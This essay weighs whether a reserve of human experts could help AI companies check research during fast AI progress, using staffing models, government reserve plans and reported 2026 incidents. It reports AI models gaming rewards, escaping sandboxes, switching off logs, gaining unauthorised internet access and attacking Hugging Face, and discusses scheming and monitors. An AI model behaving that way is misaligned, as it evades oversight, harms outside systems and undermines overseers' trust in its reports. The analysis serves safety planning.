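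More evaluators would not help much if the company restricted what they could see, because they could study the permitted questions more thoroughly but would have no way to investigate the others. Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names.

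The science of evaluation is another limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to tell from an evaluation how a model will behave outside the test. In the logging example, an outside evaluator might be quicker than the company to doubt the clean runs, but would not necessarily have a better test.

Only a few people make the decisions, but that doesn't show that they can decide well alone. Each company probably needs tens of independent people around its most important decisions. A reserve of several hundred could supply them for the whole industry, if companies gave them enough access to make the work worthwhile. There is no apparent need for thousands, based on these figures.

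### What must be true before people defer to AI

Even the best evaluators will eventually be too slow to review every important decision. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how people could hand over nearly all of this work, including safety research, strategy and the development of more capable successors. People would still decide long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the world, and the AI systems would remain open to correction by a group of people or a human-run institution.

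Before the handover, people need good reason to believe that the systems are not scheming (secretly working against people). In most of its discussion, Redwood Research assumes that this problem has been dealt with separately. The systems also have to be good at work that people can't check, such as predicting new safety problems or deciding when to stop making AI more capable. They need sound judgement on questions where they may never find out whether they were right. And they have to keep all these qualities through the equivalent of years of work, as they learn more about the world and their own position in it.

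Redwood Research suggests aiming for AI systems with roughly the ability and judgement of the best human experts. The first systems don't have to be perfect, because they can work on improving the alignment and judgement of the next ones. If each new generation had an independent 2% chance of being badly misaligned, the chance of at least one such generation in ten would be about 18%. If the risk instead started at 2% and halved with each generation, the total would stay below 4% however many generations followed. Redwood Research calls the starting conditions that lead to such improvement the "Basin of Good Deference". It thinks something like this basin probably exists, but is unsure how hard it would be to reach.

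To judge whether a system is ready, people would first have to rule out anything that could make their tests very misleading, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. They would then build tests of the system's ability and alignment, and improve the system without simply training it to pass them. As in Carlsmith's physics example, some of the tests have to show that good performance carries over to work people can't check.

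Redwood Research expects people to need at least a few months to understand and verify what AI systems produce and to make the handover safe. Suppose people need three months, and the AI systems then have two years' worth of human work to do. That work would take about five weeks at 20 times human speed and a day and a half at 500 times. The faster system would save only about five weeks out of more than four months, and a more capable system may be harder to align. Redwood Research therefore recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires.

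If people rush the handover, they are most likely to cut the work needed to judge whether the system is ready. By then, they would also have given up the controls that might have contained a mistake. A scheming system could take power, and one with poor judgement could build a more capable successor too soon. Redwood Research thinks a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. But if that were impossible, it thinks a quick handover would probably still be the best option.

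Redwood Research tentatively estimates that, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers, the AI systems would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully. It also warns companies against putting off preparations for the handover because the idea is frightening, while continuing to build more powerful AI.

People can also hand over one kind of decision at a time. If AI systems were ready to take over everything except strategy, people could keep setting it until later systems were good enough. This partial deference would give a few experienced people a lot to do, but perhaps not for long, since human work could quickly become much too slow to compete.

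### Several years, twelve months or a few weeks

How much a reserve could contribute depends on takeoff speed, on which Cotra describes a wide range of views. Many economists expect AI to resemble electricity and the computer, which changed daily life while growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2% a year. At the other extreme, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a sudden jump to AI so intelligent that people would be like mice or ants in comparison. Cotra's view is between the two, with crunch time lasting perhaps a year without a deliberate slowdown.

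These speeds can be compared with the time institutions need, for example to embed evaluators. OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days after Altman's promise, and the first evaluators from Transluce were due to start a few weeks later. The table compares this delay and the planned length of some assessments with three possible lengths of crunch time.

| | Five years | Twelve months | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
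| Share of the period taken up by a 65-day delay | 4% | 18% | All of it |
| Quarterly reports that evaluators could publish | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Four-month assessments, one after another | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Six-week assessments, one after another | 43 | 8 | 0 |

If takeoff lasts several years, people have time to compare AI's research choices with their own before they trust it to direct a programme. This is also the scenario in which people will be needed longest. But companies, funders and governments could hire and train most of them normally, so a reserve's ability to start quickly would matter less. Its main use might be to relieve evaluators who had spent so long inside a company that they had come to share its staff's views. If the economists are right and AI is another ordinary technology, there may be no crunch time at all. Independent evaluators and a funder that can make large decisions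 quickly would still be useful, but people trained only for an emergency would not.

A reserve is most useful in a takeoff of about twelve months. People would probably still direct much of the research for the first few months, when Redwood Research's preparations for a handover would also need experts. Suppose AI becomes better than people at directing research after six months. Reservists who take two months to get security clearance and learn the company's systems would have four useful months left. If they had done most of this beforehand and needed only two weeks, they would have five and a half, which adds as much working time as making the reserve more than a third larger. They could also start work near the beginning, when Redwood Research's few months of human work would have to start.

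Nobody knows how long there is to prepare them. In her late 2025 interview, Cotra expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at any task they can do remotely on a computer to arrive in the early 2030s. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher sooner, by March 2028. A reserve started at the end of 2026 might have about 15 months to get ready, or five years or more.

If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, anyone not already inside the company will arrive too late. Cotra's plan to use AI labour for safety would also fail in this case. Reservists could contribute only beforehand, by helping to write and rehearse rules for stopping. For example, a board might decide that if a model switches off its logs after AI has taken over most of the company's research, training stops automatically and can't restart until three named people agree. The company would have to make sure that at least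 one of them was always available.

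## Could people held in reserve do the work that is left?

Reservists could arrive in time and still find little they can do, because AI is taking over junior research tasks first. By the time a company runs short of people, it will mostly need people who know the subject deeply, understand the company's own systems, and have earned enough trust for others to act on their judgement. Someone who arrives at short notice is unlikely to have all three.

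An engineer who joined from a bank two weeks after the claimed fix for the logging problem could rerun the 5,000 tests, but agents already do that. If the retrained model started leaving misleading comments in its code, a colleague who had worked on the previous three models might recognise the pattern. The new engineer would never have seen those models misbehave, and even if she guessed right, nobody would stop several projects based on her judgment alone.

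A reserve can close some of these gaps more easily than others. Experience takes years to gain, but an organisation can recruit people who already have it. Knowledge of a company's systems takes weeks or months to pick up and goes out of date when the systems change. Trust usually comes from watching somebody work, so it is hard to build once a crisis has started.

### What 500 newcomers would add

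Suppose a company with 500 research staff takes on 500 newcomers, and the staff spend 10% of their time helping them. The staff now do the work of 450 people. If the newcomers are 30% as productive as the staff, they add the work of another 150, and the total rises from 500 to 600. If they are only 10% as productive, they add 50, and the total stays at 500.

Newcomers get better with practice, so the result also depends on how long crunch time lasts. Suppose unprepared newcomers are 5% as productive as the staff in their first month and take up 20% of staff time. In the second month both figures are 10%. From the third month on, they are 30% as productive and still take up 10% of staff time. A prepared group starts at the third-month figures. The table shows what each group adds in total, in months of work by an experienced person.

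| Length of crunch time | Unprepared newcomers add | Prepared newcomers add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −75 | 100 |
| 3 months | 25 | 300 |
| 12 months | 925 | 1,200 |

On these assumptions, preparation multiplies the newcomers' contribution by 12 if crunch time lasts three months, but raises it by only about 30% if crunch time lasts a year.

These totals treat all research work as interchangeable, but according to the mismatch objection it is not. Helping the newcomers takes the full time of 50 people. If only 100 of the staff know the systems well enough to help, each of them loses half their time, and they are probably the people who direct and check the AI's work.

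Suppose those 100 are the only staff who can supervise AI research, and each can handle 50 researcher-equivalents, as assumed earlier. Together they could handle 5,000 before the newcomers came, and can handle 2,500 afterwards. If the newcomers can't check AI work at all, the surge has halved the AI research that the company can use. If each of the 500 newcomers can handle 15 researcher-equivalents, 30% of what an experienced person can, they add 7,500 and bring the total to 10,000, twice what it was before the surge. A company should therefore find out whether its reservists can check AI work, even slowly, before it worries about how many it has.

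AI could also reduce the time staff spend helping newcomers. Some OpenAI teams have already seen fewer researchers come to their help sessions. If agents answered most of the newcomers' questions and staff lost only 2% of their time, the total would be 640 with newcomers at 30% productivity, and 540 with newcomers at 10%. But agents can only pass on information they can find, so if the staff stopped trusting one of their tests last spring and nobody wrote down why, a newcomer would have to learn the reason from a person.

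### If more researchers were enough

A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argued that if ordinary research labour were enough to solve alignment, hiring every capable person now would solve it. Anyone who doubts that should also doubt that a few hundred reservists would be enough later. The argument also applies to automated researchers if they only supply more ordinary labour.

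Nobody has tried hiring alignment researchers on a very large scale, so the fact that alignment remains unsolved is weak evidence that more labour wouldn't help. Hiring 10,000 researchers at $300,000 each would cost $3 billion a year, and most of them would need training from the few people who already know the field. Some of the work also can't be done until the systems it concerns exist, however many people a company has hired.

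The argument is even weaker against reserve staff who check research, because a reviewer only has to find one fatal flaw to reject a bad experiment, which is much easier than solving alignment. The argument is more convincing for conceptual questions on which experts already disagree.

### What an organisation can prepare beforehand

An organisation can choose reserve staff for expertise they already have, let them practise on the tools they would use, and complete their background checks years before it needs them.

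Specialists from other fields may be especially suited to a reserve because they can check work by the standards of their own subject. A biologist could judge whether an AI-designed screening method would miss a dangerous DNA sequence. A security specialist checking the logging fix could test whether an agent can edit the log files without switching off the software. The 5,000 clean runs wouldn't reveal this. Neither specialist would need to know much about how the company trains its models.

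Mathematicians could help quickly where a computer has already checked the proof. If all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts had come with a proof checked in Lean, 20 mathematicians could have reviewed them in less than a week, at the hour per manuscript assumed earlier.

One precedent is RAMP, a British effort during the COVID pandemic in which academics reviewed hundreds of preprints (papers that journals had not yet reviewed) within days of their release to help civil servants make sense of the evidence. *Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and technicalities, the username of Gavin Leech, 2022) cites it as an example of useful emergency work. But the preprints were public, so the reviewers needed no access to anyone's internal systems, and most could assume that the authors were trying to be right. People checking research in crunch time might need such access and might not be able to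 make that assumption.

Practice would also show who is good at checking. An organisation could send each reservist 40 AI-written research reports a year, each with a planted error, and count the errors they find. Someone who finds 30 has a catch rate of about 75%, give or take 13 percentage points. A company would then have some reason to rely on the judgement of someone it had never worked with, although the test would not measure loyalty. Repeating the test every year with reports written by new models would show whose skills had become outdated.

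### Fifty grants in six weeks

Cotra's emergency grantmaking after FTX collapsed was a small real-life case of surge staffing. She was unsurprisingly dissatisfied with how deeply she could look into the 50 grants, since six weeks at 40 hours a week would have left her less than five hours for each.

She was hardly an outsider, since she lacked only practice at this particular job. By 2024 she was leading the organisation's technical AI safety grantmaking, according to 80,000 Hours. Her experience is better evidence for moving existing staff between teams than for bringing in outsiders. An AI company could prepare for such moves with little staff time by keeping a list of product engineers and managers who could join a safety team, and having them spend a week there every year.

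Quick decisions were also more acceptable for Cotra's grants than they would be for a powerful model. A funder that makes a poor grant mostly loses the money, and applicants who had been counting on FTX needed an answer soon. If Cotra had spent the six weeks examining claimed fixes, at the two days each assumed earlier, she would have finished 15. In five hours per fix, she could have read the write-up and sampled a little of the training data, which might catch a careless mistake but probably not a hidden one. It is also unclear how much better the grants would have been if she had spent longer on them.

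### The National AI Reserve Corps

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in November 2025, contains the most detailed design for a reserve. It covers emergencies in which the US government needs outside experts within days or weeks, such as the theft of a leading model or an autonomous agent escaping its constraints and spreading across networks.

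LawAI and its partner considered permanent staff a poor substitute for a reserve. Employing hundreds of specialists at salaries competitive with private companies would cost too much, and federal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. The government also can't know which specialists the next emergency will require. Because AI changes so fast, the people with the most current knowledge usually work at its frontier, mostly outside government.

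The government would vet members of the proposed National AI Reserve Corps and give them security clearances before any emergency. It would call them up for short periods as Special Government Employees, a status for outsiders who do temporary federal work. Members would train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to military reservists'.

Without such preparation, even the faster federal hiring routes often take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest levels take from six months to over a year. A reservist who applied for one of the highest levels at the start of a twelve-month crunch time might receive it only as the crunch time ended. The two months allowed in the earlier example would be optimistic for this kind of work. Many AI experts in the United States aren't citizens and couldn't get a clearance, and rules about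 past drug use could exclude or discourage others.

Vetting people early avoids delay, but it doesn't ensure that they will be free to come. Many experts own shares or options in AI companies, and selling them for a few weeks' service is unattractive. Employers may also refuse to lend out staff in an emergency that makes their skills more valuable to the employer.

In crunch time, this competition for staff could undermine the reserve. Suppose it had 200 members and half came from the safety teams of AI companies. Calling up the reserve would take 100 people away from the systems that most needed checking. The government would gain advice that didn't come through the companies' management, which could be very valuable, but the number of people able to check AI research would stay the same. Recruiting from universities and nonprofits instead would avoid drawing people away from the safety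 teams, but those recruits may have had less access to the newest models.

LawAI also recommends arrangements that wouldn't require a corps, such as "zero-hour" contracts that keep outside experts on retainer. The government could use these to hire an existing team, whose members would already know how to work together. The contracts wouldn't increase the number of experts, though, and they would still have to specify what happens to the team's other clients in an emergency.

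### The reserve ordered in June 2026

The US government has since ordered something similar, in far less detail. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would come from outside government and support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 October.

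The office could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone, because the order only required it to begin. The memorandum makes everything in it subject to available funds, and sets no size, vetting rules or tasks for the reserve. The office doesn't appear to have announced any of these since. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed the time clearances take among the practical difficulties.

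Other parts of the memorandum could help a reserve indirectly. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with vetting the companies' staff. If the government vets staff through these partnerships, it could clear them faster for the reserve, but they would still have the conflicts of interest that LawAI describes.

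The reserve's purpose is harder to guess. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" in some detail, but its published sections never assign that work to anybody. The reserve would be an obvious choice, and the classified annex that the memorandum orders may contain more detail. But most of the memorandum is about getting national security agencies to adopt AI faster, so reservists could spend their service helping an agency install a new model without ever examining whether it was safe.

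### What happened to ALERT

The plan for an Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT, was older than either government scheme and went further towards recruiting people. (Longtermists give great weight to how actions affect the distant future.) In 2022 Kulveit and technicalities proposed gathering 30 to 50 reservists, each with a more than 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would keep its legal registration up to date and some money in the bank, employ someone to watch for trouble, and bring the reservists together every year for a one- or two-week exercise.

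The proposal drew on Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy group that had formed during the pandemic. The group was effective only because its core members already knew each other, and its founders thought it would have done much better if the members had trained together first. It most often lacked project managers who also understood research, so the founders wanted ALERT to have more managers than it needed. Spare people would also matter because, if each reservist has a 90% chance of being available, a team of eight will have all its members only 43% of the time.

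The organisers later reported in a comment under *Case for emergency response teams* that they had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. Another commenter complained that nobody had a good idea of what such a team would do in an AI emergency.

The project then faded. In Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that several people had each taken up the idea and given up. He thought it needed better execution rather than more theory, and restarted it on a small budget under the name Sentinel. One donor had the impression, though he thought he might be misremembering, that Open Philanthropy had hesitated to support such projects because it wanted an exceptionally strong leader. If so, ALERT had trouble finding the kind of trusted person a reserve is meant to provide.

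By 2024, Sentinel had four forecasters and a response team of ten, according to *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024). The response team was deliberately made up of generalists and was usually dormant, though it had a trial run when Iran attacked Israel. Sempere was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than that it could do anything about one.

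Rai Sur and Sempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* in November that they had cut back emergency response that year for lack of money. They still liked the idea of people who had agreed to help in an emergency, but called their own reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They wanted to replace it with an alert system in which volunteers would sign up and list their skills. On an undated page, Sentinel lists nine members of its response team and calls the team "somewhat inactive".

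Sentinel's forecasters lasted better than its response team, perhaps because they had a weekly report to publish while the response team had nothing to do between emergencies. Sentinel was tiny, so its history is weak evidence about a government reserve with salaries and legal protection. But it suggests that people who sign up for a reserve will gradually become unavailable unless somebody gives them regular work.

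Sentinel's founders also took encouragement from VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that told Californians where they could get a COVID vaccine. The volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, phoned pharmacies and collected posts from county health departments, and within days they had better information than the state did. Their example may not carry over to crunch time, because AI agents could now do much of that work. The volunteers' less replaceable contribution was noticing that nobody was responsible for the problem and deciding to take it on, which required very few people.

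### Which jobs the members would do

The three schemes cover different parts of the work. Some entries in the table are inferences, because none of the schemes divides the work into doing, directing, checking and deciding.

| | National AI Reserve Corps | NSPM-11 reserve | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Security, engineering and forensic work in an emergency | Unspecified support for agencies | Research, data collection and publicity |
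| Directing | Not a main purpose | Unspecified | Dividing a problem into parts and managing teams |
| Checking | Testing suspect models and systems | Possible, but unspecified | Reviewing new evidence |
| Deciding | Officials decide | Officials decide | Its own staff decide when to act |
| Place of AI in the design | Source of the emergency | Technology for agencies to adopt | One possible threat among several |

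None of these designs depends on AI that can do research. Sentinel comes closest to using AI labour, with language models that sort through about two million news items a week for its forecasters. In the Reserve Corps proposal, AI appears mainly as the thing that has gone wrong. The proposal could still be useful in crunch time, because someone who can take apart a compromised model could probably also test a claimed fix. But AI agents are already learning to do much of the rest of a reservist's work in these schemes, such as collecting data or writing emergency software.

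A company could adapt the designs by changing what the reservists practise. At a yearly exercise, it could give them a week's output from its own agents, with some planted errors, and ask which results they would stop. The Reserve Corps already includes regular exercises, so this would mainly require AI companies to share their tools and some real research. Companies have been reluctant to give even their embedded evaluators everything they ask for, and might be more reluctant with several hundred people who work for somebody else most of the year.

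## What if AI labour is withheld, paused or not trusted?

The case against a reserve mostly depends on AI labour being available to do the work instead. The insurance argument is that an organisation should keep people ready in case it cannot use its AI, much as a hospital keeps a backup generator.

In the additive model, a company with 500 people and AI labour worth 100,000 researchers increases its research by only 0.5% if it doubles its people. If it loses all its AI labour, doubling its people doubles its research. If it keeps a tenth of its original AI labour, perhaps from older models, doubling its people adds about 5%. If it keeps only a hundredth, doubling them adds 33%.

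In the bottleneck model, however, extra checkers are useless if AI labour falls far enough. The 500 people can supervise 25,000 researcher-equivalents, at 50 each. If AI labour falls to 10,000, 200 people can supervise all of it and the other 300 have nothing to check. A reserve meant as insurance against this therefore needs people who can do research themselves. Many good checkers could do that too, but a reservist who has spent three years practising only on AI-written reports may be out of the habit of doing research.

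### How AI labour could go missing

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself and sell one just good enough to beat theirs. It would lose some revenue but protect its secrets, and it could use the better model to build the next one. She bets that this won't happen early in crunch time, when she expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other and under pressure from investors to sell. The gap could widen later if better AI makes AI research faster, because the company that reaches each stage first would also speed up first.

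Outsiders might also be unable to afford a model that is for sale. The company could use the same chips to train its next model, so it might charge an enormous price for their use. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agent's price would have to rise almost 40-fold before it cost as much per hour as a person.

Cotra suggests that a funder could protect itself by owning chips, renting them out in normal times and taking them back in crunch time. The funder would still need a deal to run the latest models on them. A less drastic hedge is to hold shares in Nvidia or other companies that benefit from AI's growth. Suppose a foundation puts $1 billion into such shares, and the price of computing power then rises tenfold while the shares triple in value. The foundation could then buy 30% of the computing power it could have bought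 at the start, compared with 10% if it had held cash.

Money wouldn't help if AI became excellent at improving AI but stayed poor at everything else, including safety research. Cotra compares such systems to AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no broader awareness. These systems might search almost blindly until they found a design that quickly became far more general.

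Finally, the AI might work against its users and do bad safety work on purpose. Cotra hopes that companies would have to disclose this and that governments would then slow development, but she says "we're just on our own" then, because people would have to use the extra time without AI's help. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques could still get useful work out of early systems. A company may discover the problem late. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in cybersecurity incidents in 2026.

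Cotra thinks a different failure is most likely. She expects a company with the equivalent of 100,000 researchers might put only 100 of them on safety, because it feels it has to stay ahead of its competitors. In that case, 100 reservists would double the labour for safety, at least by headcount. A company that won't spare computing power for safety may not want the reservists either, so they would probably have to work for a government or a nonprofit.

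### The interruptions of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work item by item. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

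Safety research ran on the same clusters as everything else, so it lost access to AI too. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, and later said the pause "did not halt all research".

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

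AI did much of the safety work in those 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software relies on. Escape is an unusually good task for agents because it is easy to check whether they succeeded. People still had to fix the flaws and decide when it was safe to restart training.

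A small number of outsiders helped OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) says it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, early in its response to the July attack. The METR and Redwood Research employees who examined its monitoring system were at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were accompanied on site. If every reservist needed an escort, calling up 50 would occupy many of OpenAI's own staff.

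OpenAI had also lost some of its most experienced people by the time it announced the first pause. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who also had senior safety experience, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Former staff like these might be a company's best reservists, provided they were willing to return and had not joined a competitor. They would know the systems, and their colleagues would already have reasons to trust their judgement.

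Anthropic's largest staff move came before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company decided in early April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two to three months, they did roughly 30 person-years of work.

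That is surge staffing on a larger scale than ALERT ever planned, and Anthropic did it without an outside reserve. The engineers already had contracts, accounts and colleagues who knew them. But AI labour was available at the time, and Anthropic needed more people partly because it was using more agents than its older access controls could handle.

In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and it was producing them faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding cheating. After the July incidents, it paused training in the higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review.

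More reviewers might have shortened that wait, but only if they were careful. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Customers also lost access to AI when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days after its launch. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, attributes the suspension to US export controls but gives no details.

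The table compares these interruptions with the two weeks that a well-prepared reservist might need to start work.

| Interruption | Length | Time left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | None |
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | None |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | About 18 days | About 4 days |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments | About a month | About 2 weeks |
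| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Perhaps a few weeks |

A reservist who needed two months for clearance and training would have missed almost all of this. The companies could end these pauses once they had repaired particular weaknesses, but a pause might last much longer if nobody could tell whether a model was trustworthy.

### Between training a model and using it

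Some people in AI safety expect researchers to be scarcest just after a company has trained a dangerous model. According to an argument that circulated in 2025, about 90% of the safety work that matters falls between when a company trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe if handled carelessly and when it starts using that model internally. Until such a model exists, researchers can only experiment on weaker ones, which are poor substitutes.

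During this period, each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue and help its rivals catch up. The company might also have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. It would therefore be worth spending months beforehand to save days or even hours. Early experiments might show which of two techniques to try first, even if their exact numbers mean little. They would also produce reusable tools and show who is good at which kind of work.

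Knowing who is good at what would help a company decide whom to call up. Suppose it needs 1,000 researcher-days of work before it can safely use the model. Its 50 safety researchers would take 20 working days. If 50 equally good reservists joined after ten working days, and the work divided evenly, they would all finish on day 15. If the reservists started at once, they would all finish on day 10. If each working day saved were worth $1 billion, the reservists would save $5 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second.

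One critic replied that early experiments could do more harm than good. People tend to read too much into weak evidence, so they might enter the critical period with confident but wrong ideas and overlook a fatal problem. A supporter of the argument accepted that this was a real danger. Reservists who had practised only on older models could have the same false confidence.

Another objection is that crunch time may have no clear beginning. A company might keep adding models and tools to a system already in use and notice only later that it had become dangerous. The events of 2026 suggest that a model can also do damage before its developer has finished testing it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and escaped during an evaluation. A company that waits until training ends to call up reserve staff may be too late.

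The argument also holds if people work with an older model. While a company decides whether it can use its new model, it still has the previous one, which could do much of the safety work on its successor.

### Falling back on older AI

The strongest reply to the insurance argument is that an organisation that loses the best AI will usually fall back on last year's model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the leading ones. So the relevant comparison is between people with the best AI and people with slightly worse AI.

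Hugging Face had to switch from commercial models to an open-weight one during the July attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. At a minute per event, one person reading the log would have needed about seven working weeks.

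The fallback model may be much less than four months old. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards. It had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training.

Older models can also do alignment research on newer ones. For example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That work had measurable goals, so it doesn't show that an older model could do everything people would need to do under the insurance argument.

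A fallback also takes preparation. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own systems before an incident, but some lack the machines or expertise to do this. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that delays in fitting AI into real projects and other difficulties in speeding up safety and security work could halve the benefit of AI labour. An organisation that had never tried its fallback would probably lose more of that benefit.

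Preparation can include arranging access to AI models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users fuller access for security work. If Hugging Face had joined before July, its staff might not have needed to switch models.

Governments could make open models harder to use. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that some US lawmakers want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI. An organisation that had already downloaded a model would still have a working copy but might no longer be allowed to run it.

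### When older AI isn't enough

A company that kept its best model to itself would do little damage at the start of crunch time, when outsiders could use models only a few months behind. But if AI research has become ten times faster, a four-month gap equals more than three years of progress at the old pace. Open models may then be too weak to contribute much to research on the newest systems. Outside researchers would also be unable to contribute much unless the company gave them access, and giving access to a few independent experts would help more than a larger reserve.

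High computing prices can also put open models out of reach, because someone still has to pay for the chips. But open models solve one problem with Cotra's hedge, since a funder that owns chips can always run an open model on them. A funder would need people to replace AI labour only if it had no chips and couldn't afford to rent them, and even then a smaller model might cost less than a salary.

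Older models don't help when AI is good at improving AI but bad at the work people need. If the newest model can't judge whether a policy would survive a hostile government, last year's model probably can't either. This shortage of capable AI labour could also last for most of crunch time. Reservists with years of experience as negotiators, biologists or philosophers could fill it, and they could do some of the work before they were called up.

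The effect of losing trust in a model is harder to assess because older models may or may not share its fault. OpenAI reported in July that a new model often kept looking for ways round its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user, so the earlier models would have been safer for that work. But Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of narrow goals, both of which it had described in documents about previous models.

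Faulty training may be one reason such problems recur. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. But if a company had used flawed environments for several generations of models, going back one generation might not remove the fault.

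Suppose the company in the logging example finds that its previous model also switches off the logs. It could try an open model from another developer, but it might know even less about that model's faults. People might have to read the records of the 5,000 test runs themselves. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than ten working weeks, or ten people just over a week. These readers would need to know what to look for, but the company would not need hundreds of them.

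People would have the most work to do if a government ordered every company to stop using advanced AI, including older systems, because no AI labour would be left. But AI development would largely stop too, so organisations would have time to hire and train people in the ordinary way. A human reserve would be much more urgent if one company or country lost its AI while its competitors kept theirs.

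## Is a human reserve a good use of scarce preparation effort?

A reserve could be good insurance and still take too much money and senior attention. Both could instead go to protective equipment, better tools for checking research, or computing power, and an organisation with two or three years to prepare probably can't do all of these well.

### Preparing what AI will be worst at

The case against a reserve rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work it is relatively best at, even if the other party is better at everything. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people preparing now should ask what AI systems in crunch time will be "most comparatively disadvantaged in". Those systems will understand the situation better than anyone does today, and will think and act faster. Someone who spends 2027 on research that AI could do in an afternoon in 2029 has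 mostly wasted the year. They would do better to work on something that takes a long time no matter how capable the people or machines doing it are.

One of Cotra's examples is stockpiling masks, vaccines and other protective equipment, because AI that can help someone design a disease might arrive well before AI that can run a factory. Another is building social consensus. She thinks people need years to get used to an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI down before leaders would think of asking AI to work out the details. AI could then draft the treaty quickly, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet and agree to it.

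*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses which problems people can leave to more advanced AI. Sometimes waiting makes sense. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand mostly helps patients in the time before the AI arrives, because the AI will then discover far more. A reservist who spends three years learning to run today's standard safety experiments is in much the same position.

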